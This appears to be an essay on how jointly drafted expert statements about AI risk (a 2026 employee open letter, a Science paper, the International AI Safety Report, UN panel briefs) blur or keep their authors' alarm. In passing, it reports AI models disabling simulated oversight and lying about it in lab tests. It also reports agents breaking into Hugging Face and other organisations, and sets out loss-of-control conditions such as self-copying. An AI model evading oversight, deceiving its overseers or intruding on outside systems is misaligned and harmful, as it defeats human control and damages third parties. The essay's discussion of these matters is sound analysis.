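None of the four documents contains both a reference to extinction and a call to limit AI development. The sample is small, but drafters have an incentive to avoid combining the two, since every extra claim gives somebody a reason not to sign.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

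"Pacing the Frontier" is a few short paragraphs long. The signatories note that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that capabilities then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

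Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A first-day copy of the list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) reported that the total was 1,324 by 2 August.

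Signing this letter was much safer than joining the 13 people behind the "Right to Warn" letter two years earlier. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter within about a day. Even so, 267 people on the first day's list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. Most employees are not on the list. One estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic, 3% of OpenAI and 2% of Google's AI staff.

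That estimate appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, along with a dispute about the letter's wording. Nate Soares went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He thought the public would read "emerging risks" as today's problems, such as AI agents that break into other companies' systems, while a signatory could privately read it as machines that improve and copy themselves until humanity is crushed. Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

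Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. He considered the letter "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and approved of that, because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree to prepare for it.

His defence works if the aim is to show a government that staff at rival companies want the same preparations. The letter is a much worse way to tell the public what those staff fear. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed it, and nobody could have guessed from its wording what they would post six weeks later.

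The organisers did find a way to recover some of the missing detail, by letting signatories add comments under their own names. On the first day 70 people had done so, and they disagreed widely:

- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but that a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.
- Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously.
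- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Other joint statements should copy this design because it lets readers see what all the signatories agreed to and why some of them agreed. But only about 6% of signatories commented, and most people who heard about the letter probably learned only how many people signed it and what it requested.

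Some readers also got a stronger request than the employees had made. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a newsletter that sympathised with the letter, described it as making the case that AI development "must be deliberately paced", whereas the employees had written that society "may need the option" of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, kept the condition that the tools were for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary".

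It isn't clear how much such letters achieve. One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought employees' letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI staff demanded Sam Altman's return, but doubted that this one would change US policy. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters extremely useful. In this reader's experience, officials know they can't judge what is important in AI, and a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

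### A joint argument in Science

A smaller group can agree on much more. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which appeared in Science in May 2024, had 25 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In about four pages, they explained that they were worried because companies were moving towards systems that act on their own and pursue goals, while research on making such systems safe was lagging and governments had barely begun to address them. They wrote that unchecked progress could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

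They also demanded that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and related problems, and that governments prepare to restrict dangerous systems. The paper therefore combines the two things that the open letters kept apart, but it still gives no probability of extinction. Because its authors chose to write together, their agreement is weak evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

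### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report* includes contributors who would probably not sign the same open letter. Its senior advisers include Hinton and Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and Thomas Dietterich, who refused to answer the best-known survey on the subject. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, is in the writing group. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed the February 2026 edition, although it assesses risks from their products.

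Neither the reviewers nor the advisory panel can veto the AI report's content. Bengio and colleagues explain that the independent writing team had full discretion over the content, and that the writers consider reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate". Governments nominated members of the advisory panel, which gave only technical feedback. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, needs governments to approve its main summaries line by line, which gives officials a chance to remove frightening sentences. Unlike the paper in Science, the AI report makes no policy recommendations.

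The writers set out both views on loss of control and trace the disagreement to the three conditions for losing control: capability, propensity and opportunity. For each condition, they describe the evidence and its limits. In laboratory tests, for example, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks for renting computing power, which an AI would have to pass to copy itself without help.

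This is more useful than a compromise, because a sceptic and a pessimist can each see which findings ought to change their mind. The weak point is the phrase "some experts", because a reader can't tell whether the split is even or 95 to 5. The writers also don't put a number on the risk, although they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities. They conclude that its likelihood is uncertain and its severity potentially extreme.

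### What the same people say in their own names

Hinton has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg notes. Narayanan would reject that estimate and the practice of estimating such odds. A report that both men advised could not adopt either man's opinion as its conclusion.

Bengio's remarks are the easiest to compare across roles. When the 2026 edition of the report came out, Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) marked which remarks he made as its chair and which as a researcher. Asked as a researcher whether anyone would solve alignment before AI transforms the world, he answered, "I really don't know," which is hardly more alarming than the report.

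By September Bengio sounded very different. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) called recent security incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". A week later he told the news agency AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face between the February report and these remarks, so the difference can't fairly be attributed to the format.

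Two texts from the same week make a fairer comparison. On 21 September the UN Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, published its brief on the break-in. Its 40 members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said the Council faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies "offer no convincing technical solutions".

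The speech is blunter, particularly about the companies, but the panel's press release also warned that training can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions" and that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". In this case, agreeing on a text with 39 other people seems to have softened Bengio's wording somewhat but removed very little of the substance.

### Does joint drafting remove errors or alarm?

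Climate science has a longer record of expert reports. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues published "Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?" They argued that scientific assessments, especially the IPCC's, had underestimated some important effects of warming more often than they had exaggerated them. They suspected that professional norms of restraint and scepticism lead scientists to hold dramatic results to a higher standard than dull ones before endorsing them.

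In 2007, for example, the IPCC's sea-level projections for the coming century left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because scientists had no agreed way to estimate them. These changes were the most frightening part of the risk. The IPCC disclosed the omission, but a range in centimetres is much easier to quote than a note about what it excludes.

There are good objections to treating this as a general law. The same round of IPCC reports included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a wild exaggeration that reviewers failed to stop and the IPCC withdrew in 2010. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues later checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. After they adjusted for differences between assumed and actual influences on the climate, such as greenhouse gas levels, 14 were consistent with the warming that followed. Brysse and her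 colleagues also acknowledged some overestimates. The tendency they described may be strongest where scientists understand the process least, which would make it more relevant to AI.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the 2026 AI report that when models showed dangerous behaviour in the laboratory, they typically failed in basic ways or were detected. That summer OpenAI's agents were loose on the internet for several days before the company realised, according to the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic found that Claude models had been breaking into outside organisations since April. The report's mistake may be an example of least drama, but its age explains the mistake at least as well. It covered evidence only up to December 2025, and at least one of OpenAI's models was newer than that. The lead writers and Bengio had already admitted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can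 track* that they needed to publish updates between editions.

Another expert report got the direction right. On 1 July 2026, the preliminary report of a UN panel of forty experts from every region warned that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities (United Nations, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in 15 days later, so the panel had evidently agreed on an alarming finding in time for it to be useful.

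Joint drafting can remove errors or expressions of alarm, depending on why somebody objects to a sentence. If Bender or Gebru had seen the pause letter beforehand, they could have pointed out that it misused their paper, and the drafters would have fixed the mistake. Somebody who objects to a 10% chance of extinction usually can't show that the figure is wrong and just has a different opinion. Deleting the figure removes information about what some experts believe. Joint drafting also deletes confident reassurance in the same way.

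Suppose five advisers put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. The strongest statement they would all accept may be that nobody can rule it out, which is also true of an asteroid strike next year. A report could instead print all five estimates, anonymously if the advisers preferred. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the estimates are still guesses, and the report could include that objection.
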